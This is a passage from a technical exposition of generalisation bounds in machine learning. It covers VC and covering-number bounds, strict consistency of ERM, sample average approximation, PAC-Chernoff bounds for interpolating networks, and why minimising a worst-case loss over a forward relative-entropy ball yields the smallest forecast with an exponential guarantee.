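If some model's training loss is too low by more than $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least one half its loss on the second sample exceeds its training loss by more than $\varepsilon/2$. (This requires $n\varepsilon^2 \geq 2$.) Now pool the $2n$ points and, for each pair of points from the two samples, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. The pool admits at most $\Pi(2n)$ labellings, and these do not depend on the coins. For each labelling, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of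 so large a difference by $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$. Adding up gives

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_\theta \big\{L(\theta) - L_n(\theta)\big\} > \varepsilon\Big) \leq 2\,\Pi(2n)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

For straight lines and 1,000 samples, $\Pi(2000)$ is about four million and the 95% margin is 38.9 percentage points, so a line with 10% training error gets a limit of 48.9%. Most of the increase over 16.4% comes from replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/2$ and from using Hoeffding's inequality, which does not tighten when the error rate is low. A later version, which bounds $(L - L_n)/\sqrt{L}$ instead of $L - L_n$, gives a limit of 23.6%.

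The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $h$ is the largest number of points on which the class can produce all $2^h$ labellings. It is 3 for lines in the plane. If $h$ is finite, the growth function is at most $(em/h)^h$ for $m \geq h$. This grows only polynomially in $m$, so the exponential factor drives the bound to zero as the sample grows. If $h$ is infinite, $\Pi(2n) = 2^{2n}$ and the bound exceeds 1 at every sample size.

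Large networks are close to this second situation at the sample sizes people use. Masegosa and Ortega repeated a 2017 experiment by Zhang and co-authors, training the Inception network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 10.13% on the test images, which is chance level. Any bound that holds for every model in this class and every data distribution has to allow for a gap of about 90 percentage points.

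For graded losses, a covering number takes the place of the growth function. Suppose a finite set of $N(\eta)$ models covers the class, in the sense that every model's loss is within $\eta$ of the loss of some model in the set at every data point. The union bound holds for the finite set, and moving from any other model to its neighbour and back costs at most $2\eta$. For losses between 0 and 1, every model then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

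$$L(\theta) \leq L_n(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(N(\eta)/\delta)}{2n}} + 2\eta.$$

If a model has ten parameters between 0 and 1, and its loss never changes by more than the largest change in any parameter, a grid of $50^{10}$ models covers the class at $\eta = 0.01$. With 1,000 samples, the margin is 16.5 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a fixed model. This kind of cover does not suit the 0-1 loss, because that loss can jump from 0 to 1 after a tiny change in a parameter.

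### Uniform convergence on one side

The bounds above give sufficient conditions for trusting the training loss of an ERM model. In 1989, Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave a condition that they proved is both necessary and sufficient, under a careful definition of success.

ERM is normally called consistent if both the training loss and the population loss of the chosen model converge to the lowest population loss in the class. This can hold for a trivial reason. However badly a class overfits, adding one model with a lower loss than every other model on every data point makes ERM consistent, because ERM always picks that model.

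Strict consistency excludes such cases. For every threshold $c$, consider only the models with $L(\theta) \geq c$. If there are any, their lowest empirical loss has to converge in probability to their lowest population loss. Removing the good models in this way must not expose bad ones that look good on the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem says that, if the population losses of the class lie in a bounded range, ERM is strictly consistent if and only if

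$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr\Big(\sup_\theta \big\{L(\theta) - L_n(\theta)\big\} > \varepsilon\Big) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

One direction has a short proof. This one-sided convergence keeps the lowest empirical loss in a subclass from falling far below the lowest population loss, and the law of large numbers, applied to a single near-best model, keeps it from staying far above that value.

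For the converse, suppose underestimates larger than $\varepsilon$ keep occurring with a probability that does not vanish. If we divide the range of population losses into finitely many slices of width $\varepsilon/2$, such underestimates must keep occurring in at least one slice, with lower edge $c$. Each underestimated model in that slice has a population loss below $c + \varepsilon/2$, so its empirical loss is below $c - \varepsilon/2$. But it belongs to the set of models with $L(\theta) \geq c$, where every population loss is at least $c$, so strict consistency fails at this threshold.

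Overestimates are harmless here, since they can only keep ERM from selecting a model it could have used. For example, suppose no input ever occurs twice, and take the class of all classifiers that are wrong on some finite list of inputs and right everywhere else. For any training sample, one of them gets every point wrong, so its error is overestimated by 100 percentage points. ERM still works, because every classifier in the class has a population error of zero. Now take the class of classifiers that are right on a finite list and wrong everywhere else. ERM selects one that has memorised the sample, with a training error of zero and a population error of 100%.

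The theorem concerns one data distribution and doesn't give a rate of convergence. For classifiers with 0-1 loss, uniform convergence under every distribution requires a finite VC dimension.

A uniform bound also limits the excess risk. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it, in effect, as

$$L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) = \big[L(\hat\theta) - L_n(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[L_n(\hat\theta) - L_n(\theta^*)\big] + \big[L_n(\theta^*) - L(\theta^*)\big].$$

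The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\theta$ minimises the empirical loss. The last involves only the fixed model $\theta^*$. Only the first needs a uniform bound, because it depends on the random choice of $\hat\theta$. DRO can control the corresponding term differently, since its robust loss bounds the out-of-sample loss of all models simultaneously whenever the ambiguity set contains the true distribution.

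### How often does ERM pick the wrong model?

Operations researchers have used large deviations to bound the probability of a different event, that ERM picks a model that is not close to the best. *Probabilistic bounds (via large deviations) for the solutions of stochastic programming problems* (Kaniovski, King and Wets, 1995) is an early example, which derived exponential bounds for the convergence of approximate solutions. In a typical result of this kind, the probability that the chosen solution is more than a fixed distance from the set of best solutions falls exponentially with the sample size.

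The argument is simplest for finitely many options. Kleywegt and Shapiro give it in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, an early version of a paper they later published with Tito Homem-de-Mello. They start from the gap $\alpha$ between the lowest population loss and the next lowest. If every empirical loss is within $\alpha/2$ of its population loss, ERM must pick a best option. By the union bound, the probability that it fails to do so is at most a sum of Chernoff bounds, one for each option and direction of deviation. This probability therefore decays exponentially in the sample size, at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the smallest of the Chernoff rates for a deviation of $\alpha/2$. The same proof works if any option within a given tolerance of the best is acceptable. It requires the losses' moment generating functions to be finite near zero, which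 rules out heavy tails but allows some unbounded losses.

For two classifiers with population errors of 10% and 12%, $\alpha/2$ is one percentage point. At 1,000 samples, the sum of the four Chernoff bounds exceeds 1. At 10,000, the sum is 2.5%, while the actual chance of picking the worse classifier is about three in a million if the two err independently. The bound is loose because it requires both estimated losses to be accurate, when picking the better classifier only requires them to be in the right order.

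Kleywegt and Shapiro point out that nobody can calculate $\gamma$ before solving the problem. They also give an example in which choosing among three options requires an arbitrarily large sample. An event occurs with probability $1/(k+1)$. The first option always has a loss of 0. The second has a loss of $-1$ normally and $2k$ if the event occurs, and the third has a loss of 2 normally and $-k$ if it occurs. The first option is best on average. But the second looks best if the sample does not include the event, and the third looks better than the first if the sample includes the event and has $k/2$ or fewer observations. With $k = 10{,}000$, ERM therefore picks a wrong option on every possible sample of 5,000.

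*On Rate of Convergence of Optimal Solutions of Monte Carlo Approximations*, by Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello, shows that a choice based on samples can typically be exactly optimal, even with a continuum of options. Its simplest example minimises the expected distance $\mathbb{E}|Y - x|$ over all real numbers $x$. If $Y$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, the best $x$ is 0, and the estimate from 100 samples is off by about 0.1. But if $Y$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the estimate can miss 0 only if at least half the samples are $-1$ or at least half are 1. With $n$ samples, each of these events has a probability of at most $e^{-0.0589n}$. At 100 samples, their actual combined probability is below 0.1%.

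Their general result requires convex, piecewise smooth losses and a discrete distribution. In the basic case it also requires a sharp minimum, where the population loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the best solution. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the result does not apply. In *Sample Average Approximation with Heavier Tails I*, Oliveira and Thompson (2017) relax the tail conditions and obtain exponential finite-sample bounds for Hölder continuous losses with finite second moments.

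Even a model fixed in advance has a training loss below its out-of-sample loss about half the time, so picking the best model does not make its training loss reliable.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Modern networks often have a training loss near zero, and theorists call such models interpolators. Some predict well and others do not. As Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, note, a guarantee for a whole class can be too restrictive, because a complex class may still contain models that generalise well. Masegosa and Ortega therefore let the margin depend on the model and on the true data distribution. Define

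$$J_\theta(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(L(\theta) - \ell(\theta, Z))}\big], \qquad I_\theta^{-1}(s) = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \frac{J_\theta(\lambda) + s}{\lambda}.$$

The function $I_\theta^{-1}$, called the inverse rate function, gives the gap between population and empirical loss at which Chernoff's bound equals $e^{-ns}$. For a classifier with 12% error and $s = 0.0030$, it is 2.4 percentage points. Setting $s = \log(M/\delta)/n$ and applying the union bound gives the PAC-Chernoff bound: with probability at least $1 - \delta$, all $M$ models satisfy

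$$L(\theta) \leq L_n(\theta) + I_\theta^{-1}(s).$$

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The loss must be non-negative and have a finite mean, but it needs no upper bound, because only unusually low losses cause underestimates.

Masegosa and Ortega call the bound "perfectly tight" for interpolators, but much of this tightness comes from how the inverse rate function is defined. If $L_n(\theta) \leq \varepsilon$, then $L(\theta)$ is between $I_\theta^{-1}(s)$ and $I_\theta^{-1}(s) + \varepsilon$. The inverse rate function is itself defined using $L(\theta)$ and can never exceed it. When a model has zero loss on a new example with probability at least $e^{-s}$, the function equals $L(\theta)$ and the bound reduces to $L(\theta) \leq L_n(\theta) + L(\theta)$, which is true of any model with a non-negative loss. For the Inception network, $s$ is about 805, so almost any trained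 model meets this condition.

In the double descent experiment, test loss rises and then falls as the networks get larger. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 2.28 near 395,000 parameters, where the bound was 2.30. At 1.16 million parameters, the test loss was 1.72 and the bound was 1.74. The bound must follow the test loss closely for interpolators, so this match does not explain why the larger networks do better.

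The rate function is more informative when one compares two models. Call $\theta$ smoother than $\theta'$ if its rate function is at least as high for every gap up to $I_\theta^{-1}(s)$. If $\theta$ is smoother and has a training loss of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$L(\theta) \leq \varepsilon + I_\theta^{-1}(s) \leq \varepsilon + I_{\theta'}^{-1}(s) \leq \varepsilon + L(\theta').$$

Masegosa and Ortega estimated the rate functions of several Inception networks that fitted their training labels almost perfectly. The network trained with randomly cropped images and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, had a higher rate function than the one trained with neither. Its test log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was also lower, at 0.42 against 0.65. The untrained network also had a very high rate function, because its loss was close to 2.30 on every image, so a high rate function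 is a sign of quality only in a model that fits the data.

Another experiment shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The Inception network's architecture exploits the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. After the shuffle, its test accuracy fell from 74% to 42%, and its rate function fell too. A fully connected network, which has no such built-in assumption, stayed near 51%. The result fits the theory that invariance to irrelevant changes makes the loss more concentrated, and a perfect fit therefore more trustworthy.

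The theory also gives a minimum size for smooth interpolators. If a model's training loss is at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is below the best population loss $L^*$, its gap is at least $L^* - \varepsilon$. The bound then requires $\log(M/\delta)$ to be at least $n$ times the model's rate at that gap. With 50,000 samples, a rate of 0.1 and 32-bit parameters, the minimum is about 225 parameters, far fewer than real networks have.

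### Why the training sample is not enough

Computing $I_\theta^{-1}$ requires the distribution of the model's loss on new data. A perfect interpolator has zero loss on every training example, so replacing the expectations with training averages gives $J_\theta(\lambda) = 0$ and an inverse rate of zero. By this estimate, the network that memorised random labels is as good as any other. Masegosa and Ortega cite a 2024 result by Gastpar and co-authors that, under conditions resembling overparameterisation, no bound based only on the training data is tight for every distribution.

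The rate function is estimated from held-out data. The estimate of $J_\theta$ is biased downwards, so it can make the gap look too small. The same data can also be used to estimate the population loss directly, with a fixed-model bound that needs no correction for the size of the class. The rate function is therefore more useful for explaining differences between models than for certifying one of them.

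Their theorem also assumes a finite class. They suggest extending it with the results of Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*. PAC-Bayes bounds concern the average loss of a model drawn from a distribution $\rho$, which may depend on the data. They replace $\log M$ by $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, where $\pi$ is a distribution over models fixed in advance. If $\pi$ is uniform over $M$ models and $\rho$ picks one of them, the KL term equals $\log M$. If $\rho$ is $\pi$ restricted to the models that fit the data perfectly, the KL term is minus the logarithm of the probability $\pi$ gives those models, so a probability of one in a million gives the same term as choosing one of a million models. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) uses a bound of this type and notes that, among interpolators, a limit of the Bayesian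 posterior minimises it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to transformers, the architecture behind language models. For deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, its bound is much better if the model writes out intermediate steps.

In *Towards Near-Optimal Regularization in Deep Learning via the Inverse-Rate Regularizer*, Hu, Ortega and colleagues (2025) estimate the inverse rate from small batches of training data and add it to the training loss as a penalty. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased and propose using held-out data in future. Masegosa's (2026) talk *From PAC-Chernoff Bounds to Practice* reports tests of the penalty on 19 architectures and two image datasets. It lowered the test log-loss in 37 of 38 comparisons but raised accuracy in only 10.

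The talk also connects this penalty to DRO. If the training losses are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the training loss plus the estimated inverse rate equals the worst-case loss over all reweightings $Q$ of the sample with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n) \leq s$. Symmetry matters because the inverse rate depends on unusually low losses, while the worst case puts more weight on high ones. When a network gets most examples right and a few badly wrong, its losses are far from symmetric, and the two criteria differ.

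## Why does a worst-case loss carry an exponential guarantee?

The bounds above give the margin to add to the training loss. Van Parys and colleagues started from the guarantee instead. They required the probability of disappointment to fall exponentially at a rate of at least $r$, whatever distribution generates the data, and looked for the smallest loss forecast that meets this requirement. That forecast is the model's worst expected loss over all distributions $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \leq r$. Their problem allows almost any forecast, including ones that don't use ambiguity sets, so the result supports DRO without assuming it.

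### The smallest safe forecast

Suppose each data point takes one of $d$ possible values, so a distribution is a list of $d$ probabilities. Write $L_Q(\theta)$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ under a distribution $Q$. The population loss is $L_P(\theta)$, and the training loss is $L_{P_n}(\theta)$.

A predictor is any continuous function $\hat L(\theta, \nu)$ that turns a model $\theta$ and an empirical distribution $\nu$ into a loss forecast. It can ignore the order of the samples, because the order of independent samples carries no information about $P$. The training loss is a predictor, and so is the training loss plus a penalty. The guarantee is

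$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log \Pr\big(L_P(\theta) > \hat L(\theta, P_n)\big) \leq -r \qquad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } P.$$

It has to hold for every $P$ because nobody knows which one generates the data.

Van Parys and colleagues point out that most sensible forecasts meet this requirement for some $r$. As the sample grows, $P_n$ approaches $P$ and the forecast approaches $\hat L(\theta, P)$. Disappointment becomes exponentially rare if that limit is above the population loss, and nearly certain if it is below. The training loss has a limit equal to the population loss, which is why it disappoints about half the time. Adding any positive constant to it makes the probability of disappointment decay exponentially.

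A constant margin is larger than many classifiers need, though. With 0-1 loss and $r = 0.003$, it has to be Hoeffding's 3.9 percentage points, which only classifiers with an error rate near 50% require.

To compare predictors, Van Parys and colleagues call one at least as good as another if its forecast is no higher for any model and any empirical distribution. Many pairs are not comparable, because each is lower on some samples. Problems of this kind usually have many solutions that nobody can improve on and none that beats all the others. Here, however, a single predictor is at least as good as every other predictor that meets the guarantee:

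$$\hat L_r(\theta, \nu) = \max\big\{L_Q(\theta) : \mathrm{KL}(\nu\|Q) \leq r\big\}.$$

With $\nu = P_n$, this is the robust loss over the forward ball, the set of all $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \leq r$. (The reverse ball, which swaps the two arguments, is a different set.)

For a classifier with 0-1 loss, the robust loss equals the upper limit from inverting Chernoff's bound. Raising the error rate to a given level takes the least relative entropy when all the misclassified cases become more likely by one common factor and all the correctly classified cases become less likely by another. The robust loss is therefore the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(L_n\|p) \leq r$. For 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and $r = 0.003$, it is 12.5%.

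With other losses, finding the worst distribution means choosing $d$ probabilities. The published version of the paper reduces this to a search over a single number $\alpha$:

$$\hat L_r(\theta, \nu) = \min_{\alpha \,\geq\, \max_i \ell(\theta, i)} \Big\{\alpha - e^{-r}\prod_i \big(\alpha - \ell(\theta,i)\big)^{\nu(i)}\Big\}.$$

Half of this formula follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. For any $Q$ in the ball around $\nu$,

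$$\alpha - L_Q(\theta) = \sum_i Q(i)\big(\alpha - \ell(\theta,i)\big) \geq \prod_{i:\,\nu(i)>0} \left(\frac{Q(i)\,(\alpha - \ell(\theta,i))}{\nu(i)}\right)^{\nu(i)} = e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|Q)}\prod_i \big(\alpha - \ell(\theta,i)\big)^{\nu(i)}.$$

Since $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|Q)$ is at most $r$, no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above the expression in braces. The harder half of the proof shows that the worst distribution's expected loss equals this bound at the best $\alpha$. In the running example, the best $\alpha$ is about 4.52, and the formula gives 12.5% again.

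### Why the forecast is rarely too low

The proof that the robust loss meets the guarantee takes two steps. Suppose first that $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P) \leq r$. Then the true distribution $P$ is itself in the ball, and the worst expected loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under $P$. In that case the forecast does not disappoint. Put the other way round,

$$L_P(\theta) > \hat L_r(\theta, P_n) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P) > r.$$

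The second step applies Sanov's theorem to the set of all $\nu$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P) > r$. By definition, no member of this set has a relative entropy below $r$, so

$$\Pr\big(L_P(\theta) > \hat L_r(\theta, P_n)\big) \leq \Pr\big(\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P) > r\big) \leq (n+1)^d e^{-rn}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the bound and dividing by $n$ gives $d\log(n+1)/n - r$, which tends to $-r$. The radius $r$ of the ball is therefore the exponential rate at which the bound on the disappointment decays. The bound also holds at every sample size, so one can use it to calculate how many samples are enough for a given confidence level.

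Larger ambiguity sets meet the same guarantee, because enlarging the set can only raise the forecast. Van Parys and colleagues give the example of a ball in total variation distance, which measures the absolute differences between probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a suitable ball of this type contains the forward ball. For a classifier with 10% measured error and $r = 0.003$, the worst-case error over the total variation ball is 13.9%, which equals Hoeffding's limit.

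The forward ball is also the set of distributions that a likelihood ratio test does not reject. The test rejects a distribution $Q$ if the sample is much less probable under $Q$ than under the best-fitting distribution, which is $P_n$. The sample is $e^{n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q)}$ times as probable under $P_n$ as under $Q$, so the forward ball contains exactly those distributions for which this factor is at most $e^{rn}$. With 1,000 samples and $r = 0.003$, the limit is $e^3$, or about 20. If the observed error rate is 10%, the ball contains all error rates from 7.8% to 12.5%, because the sample is at least a twentieth as probable under each of them as under 10%.

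### One event for all models

In the implication above, the model $\theta$ appears only on the left. If $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P) \leq r$, then no model disappoints, however many there are. This matters because DRO chooses its model from the same data. Let $\hat\theta_r$ be the model with the lowest robust loss. It depends on the whole sample, and for ERM that dependence was what invalidated Chernoff's bound. Here it does no harm. If $\hat\theta_r$ disappoints, then some model disappoints, and this can happen only when $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P) > r$. Hence

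$$\Pr\Big(L_P(\hat\theta_r) > \min_\theta \hat L_r(\theta, P_n)\Big) \leq (n+1)^d e^{-rn}.$$

This is the same bound as for a fixed model, and it would also hold for a model picked by hand after looking at the data. Kuhn and colleagues state that, for any ambiguity set and any loss function, the robust loss is an upper limit on the out-of-sample loss of every model at once, with at least the probability that the set contains the true distribution.

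The proof avoids a union over models, but Sanov's theorem contains a union over empirical distributions, which introduces the factor $(n+1)^d$. This factor can make the bound very loose. With $d = 2$ and $r = 0.003$, the bound on the probability of disappointment at 1,000 samples is about 50,000, which is uninformative. It falls below 1 at about 5,800 samples and below 5% at about 6,900. A 5% bound at 1,000 samples requires $r = 0.0168$, which gives the earlier Sanov limit of 16.4% for the running example.

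The exponent $d$ is the number of possible data points, and real data have far more than two. With ten possible data points, the 5% guarantee at 1,000 samples requires $r = 0.072$, and the forecast for a classifier with 10% measured error rises to 25%. For 0-1 loss, the ordinary union bound gives a much lower limit of 14.7%. A classifier is either right or wrong on each of the ten points, so the union covers at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns of mistakes. In general, the union bound replaces $(n+1)^d$ with $2^d$. The argument through Sanov's theorem is more useful when losses are graded, because infinitely many models can then have different losses on the same few data points.

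A rich class of models also needs many possible data points. In the earlier example, a million classifiers make mistakes independently, which requires at least $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible data points, one for each combination of right and wrong answers. The bound does not depend directly on the number of classifiers, but with $d$ this large, the factor $(n+1)^d$ makes it useless at any realistic sample size. The decay rate is still $r$, because for fixed $d$ this factor grows only polynomially in $n$ and does not affect the limit that defines the rate.

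### Why no smaller forecast will do

Suppose someone finds a forecast of 12.5% too cautious for a measured error of 10% and lowers it to 12%. If the true error rate is 12.2%, the lowered forecast disappoints whenever the measured error is close to 10%. By the lower bound that matches Sanov's theorem, the probability of such a sample decays at a rate of about $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|0.122) = 0.0024$. The probability of disappointment cannot decay faster, so the forecast fails to meet the guaranteed rate of 0.003.

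The general proof works in the same way. Let $\hat L$ be a continuous predictor that is lower than the robust loss for some model $\theta$ at some empirical distribution $\nu_0$. Let $Q_0$ be the worst distribution for that model in the ball around $\nu_0$, so that

$$\hat L(\theta, \nu_0) < \hat L_r(\theta, \nu_0) = L_{Q_0}(\theta).$$

The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_0\|Q_0)$ may be exactly $r$, so the proof moves $Q_0$ slightly towards $\nu_0$. Because relative entropy is convex, this brings it below $r$. A second small move, towards the uniform distribution, gives every outcome a positive probability, which the lower bound requires. If both moves are small enough, the new distribution $Q_2$ still satisfies

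$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu_0\|Q_2) = r_2 < r \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{Q_2}(\theta) > \hat L(\theta, \nu_0).$$

Now let $Q_2$ generate the data. Since $\hat L$ is continuous, its forecast is too low for every empirical distribution in some neighbourhood of $\nu_0$. The probability that the sample's empirical distribution falls in this neighbourhood decays at a rate of at most $r_2$, so the predictor disappoints too often under $Q_2$ to meet the guarantee.

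The lower forecast may work well under the distribution that generates the data. It fails because the guarantee covers every distribution, including $Q_2$. Someone who could rule out $Q_2$ in advance might be able to use a smaller margin. Kuhn and colleagues describe a later result by Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn for this situation. If the true distribution belongs to a known parametric family, the optimal ambiguity set contains only members of that family, and the rate function of the parameter estimate determines the set's size.

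The guarantee so far covers every model, but a user of DRO needs a reliable forecast only for the chosen one. Van Parys and colleagues therefore posed a second problem, in which only the chosen model's forecast has to be reliable and small. The solution is again to minimise the robust loss over the forward ball, so the weaker requirement does not lower the forecast. The proof needs one more step because the chosen model can jump when the data change slightly. This step moves $\nu_0$ to a nearby point where the rival method's choice does not jump, and such points exist arbitrarily close to any $\nu_0$.

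Their predictors could depend on the sample only through its frequencies, so they could not use a smaller margin for a larger sample. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, allowed the forecast to depend on the sample size as well and found that the same robust loss is still optimal. They had to require that predictors do not become arbitrarily steep as $n$ grows. With $n$ samples, every observed frequency is a multiple of $1/n$, so without this requirement one could lower a predictor between these multiples and make it formally better without changing any actual forecast.

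### What the guarantee costs

The robust loss exceeds the training loss by a margin that depends on $r$ and on the data. The 2017 preprint by Van Parys and colleagues includes a simple approximation for small $r$. Suppose that every possible outcome has occurred in the sample, and write $Q = P_n + \Delta$, where the changes $\Delta(i)$ add up to zero. A second-order expansion of the relative entropy gives

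$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\Delta(i)^2}{P_n(i)}.$$

Moving from $P_n$ to $Q$ raises the expected loss by $\sum_i \Delta(i)\,\ell(\theta,i)$. Since the changes add up to zero, subtracting the training loss from every $\ell(\theta,i)$ makes no difference to this sum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_i \Delta(i)\big(\ell(\theta,i) - L_n(\theta)\big) \leq \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\Delta(i)^2}{P_n(i)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_i P_n(i)\big(\ell(\theta,i) - L_n(\theta)\big)^2}.$$

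In the approximate ball, the first square root is at most $\sqrt{2r}$. The second is the standard deviation of the losses in the sample, $\sigma_n(\theta)$. The two sides are equal when each $\Delta(i)$ is proportional to $P_n(i)(\ell(\theta,i) - L_n(\theta))$, which means that the worst distribution shifts probability towards outcomes with above-average losses. Therefore

$$\hat L_r(\theta, P_n) = L_n(\theta) + \sqrt{2r}\;\sigma_n(\theta) + o(\sqrt{r}).$$

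In the running example the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. At $r = 0.003$ the margin is $\sqrt{0.006} \times 0.3 = 0.023$, so the formula gives 12.3%, compared with the exact robust loss of 12.5%. The approximation is worse at $r = 0.0168$, where the formula gives 15.5% and the exact loss is 16.4%.

The exact margin grows roughly with the square root of the decay rate $r$. Quadrupling $r$ from 0.003 to 0.012 only about doubles the margin, from 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points. Van Parys and colleagues note that the formula may explain the popularity of older methods that penalise variability, such as Harry Markowitz's approach to choosing investments.

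The standard deviation also affects which model DRO selects. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the cautious model's loss never varies, so its robust loss stays at 0.11 for every $r$. The other model's robust loss is 0.10 at $r = 0$ and passes 0.11 at about $r = 0.0005$, so DRO selects the cautious model for any larger $r$.

The table compares three forecasts for a classifier at $r = 0.003$.

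| Measured error | Robust loss | Square-root formula | Constant margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

The top row shows why the square-root formula cannot replace the robust loss. A classifier with no mistakes in the sample has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula adds no margin. But if the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample without mistakes has probability $0.999^n$, which decays at a rate of only 0.001. The formula therefore underestimates the true error rate more often than a decay rate of 0.003 allows. The forward ball avoids this problem because it contains distributions that give some probability to mistakes absent from the sample.

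### What "optimal" means

"Optimal" in the subtitle of Van Parys and colleagues' paper, "Distributionally Robust Optimization Is Optimal", refers to the forecast, which their theorem minimises. The theorem does not show that the chosen model has a lower population loss than the model ERM would have chosen. Van Parys and colleagues acknowledge this in the published version. They would prefer to minimise the population loss directly, but nobody can compute it, so they minimise an upper limit that holds with increasing confidence as the sample grows.

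A model with a lower upper limit on its loss does not necessarily have a lower population loss, as the example with easy and hard cases showed. If the goal is low excess risk, the theory favours ERM when samples are large. Bennouna and Van Parys cite a 2021 theorem by Lam showing that, under mild conditions, no other way of choosing a model from the data has a smaller average excess risk in the limit of large samples.

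The theorem also compares predictors only by their exponents, so a forecast can be optimal in this sense and still be larger than necessary at every sample size. In the running example, the exact binomial limit is 11.7%, while the robust loss is 12.5%. This is consistent with the theorem because the difference disappears as the sample grows. For 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 and the same $r$, the exact limit is 12.36% and the robust loss is 12.48%.

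A fixed $r$ also keeps the forecast too high, however much data is collected. If the true error rate is 10%, the measured error converges to 10% but the forecast converges to 12.5%. At a million samples, the robust loss is still 2.5 percentage points above the measured error, compared with 0.07 for Chernoff's 95% limit, though the disappointment probability is at most $e^{-3000}$. Bennouna and Van Parys prove that no predictor that meets an exponential guarantee for every distribution can converge to the population loss, so this bias is unavoidable. A predictor can converge if the disappointment probability is allowed to decay more slowly, because the radius can then shrink.

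The 2017 preprint requires a finite list of outcomes. In the version published in 2021, a data point can be any element of a closed and bounded set of vectors, provided the loss is continuous in both the model and the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, also from 2021, extends the exponential guarantee to samples in which each observation depends on the one before.

For a fixed model, the published theorem is as strong as before, because the robust loss meets the guarantee and no smaller forecast does. For the model that minimises the robust loss, Van Parys and colleagues could prove the guarantee only after adding a constant to the forecast. The constant can be arbitrarily small, but they left open whether it is needed. The finite-sample bound does not carry over, because its factor of $(n+1)^d$ has no counterpart when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

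## Which relative-entropy ball does the argument support?

The large-deviation argument supports the forward ball, the set of all $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \leq r$. Much robust training uses the reverse ball, the set of all $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n) \leq r$. The two often give similar forecasts, but if a classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, the reverse ball's forecast is zero loss at any radius.

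The order of the arguments comes from Sanov's theorem. If $Q$ generates the data, the probability of frequencies close to $P_n$ is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q)}$. With the arguments swapped, the formula gives the probability of frequencies close to $Q$ in data generated by $P_n$. The first order applies here because the unknown distribution generated the sample. Kuhn and colleagues call the forward ball a likelihood ambiguity set and the reverse ball a Kullback–Leibler ambiguity set. In 2017 Van Parys and colleagues noted that the reverse ball appeared often in the literature but few people had studied the forward one.

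### The two dual formulas

A dual formula replaces the search for the worst distribution with a search over a single number. For the forward ball it is the earlier product formula, which can be written with logarithms:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q)\leq r} L_Q(\theta) = \min_{\alpha \,\geq\, \max_i \ell(\theta,i)} \Big\{\alpha - \exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\log(\alpha - \ell)] - r\big)\Big\}.$$

The lower limit on $\alpha$ is the largest loss over all possible outcomes, including those missing from the sample. At the optimal $\alpha$, the worst-case distribution gives each observed outcome a probability proportional to $P_n(i)/(\alpha - \ell(\theta,i))$.

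For the reverse ball, the worst distribution comes from exponential tilting, as in the proof of Cramér's theorem but towards high losses:

$$Q_\lambda(i) = \frac{P_n(i)\,e^{\ell(\theta,i)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

The number $\lambda > 0$ is called the temperature. Taking the logarithm of this definition and averaging over any $Q$ in the ball gives

$$L_Q(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda) + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[e^{\ell/\lambda}].$$

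The first term is at most $\lambda r$ and the second is never positive. Hence

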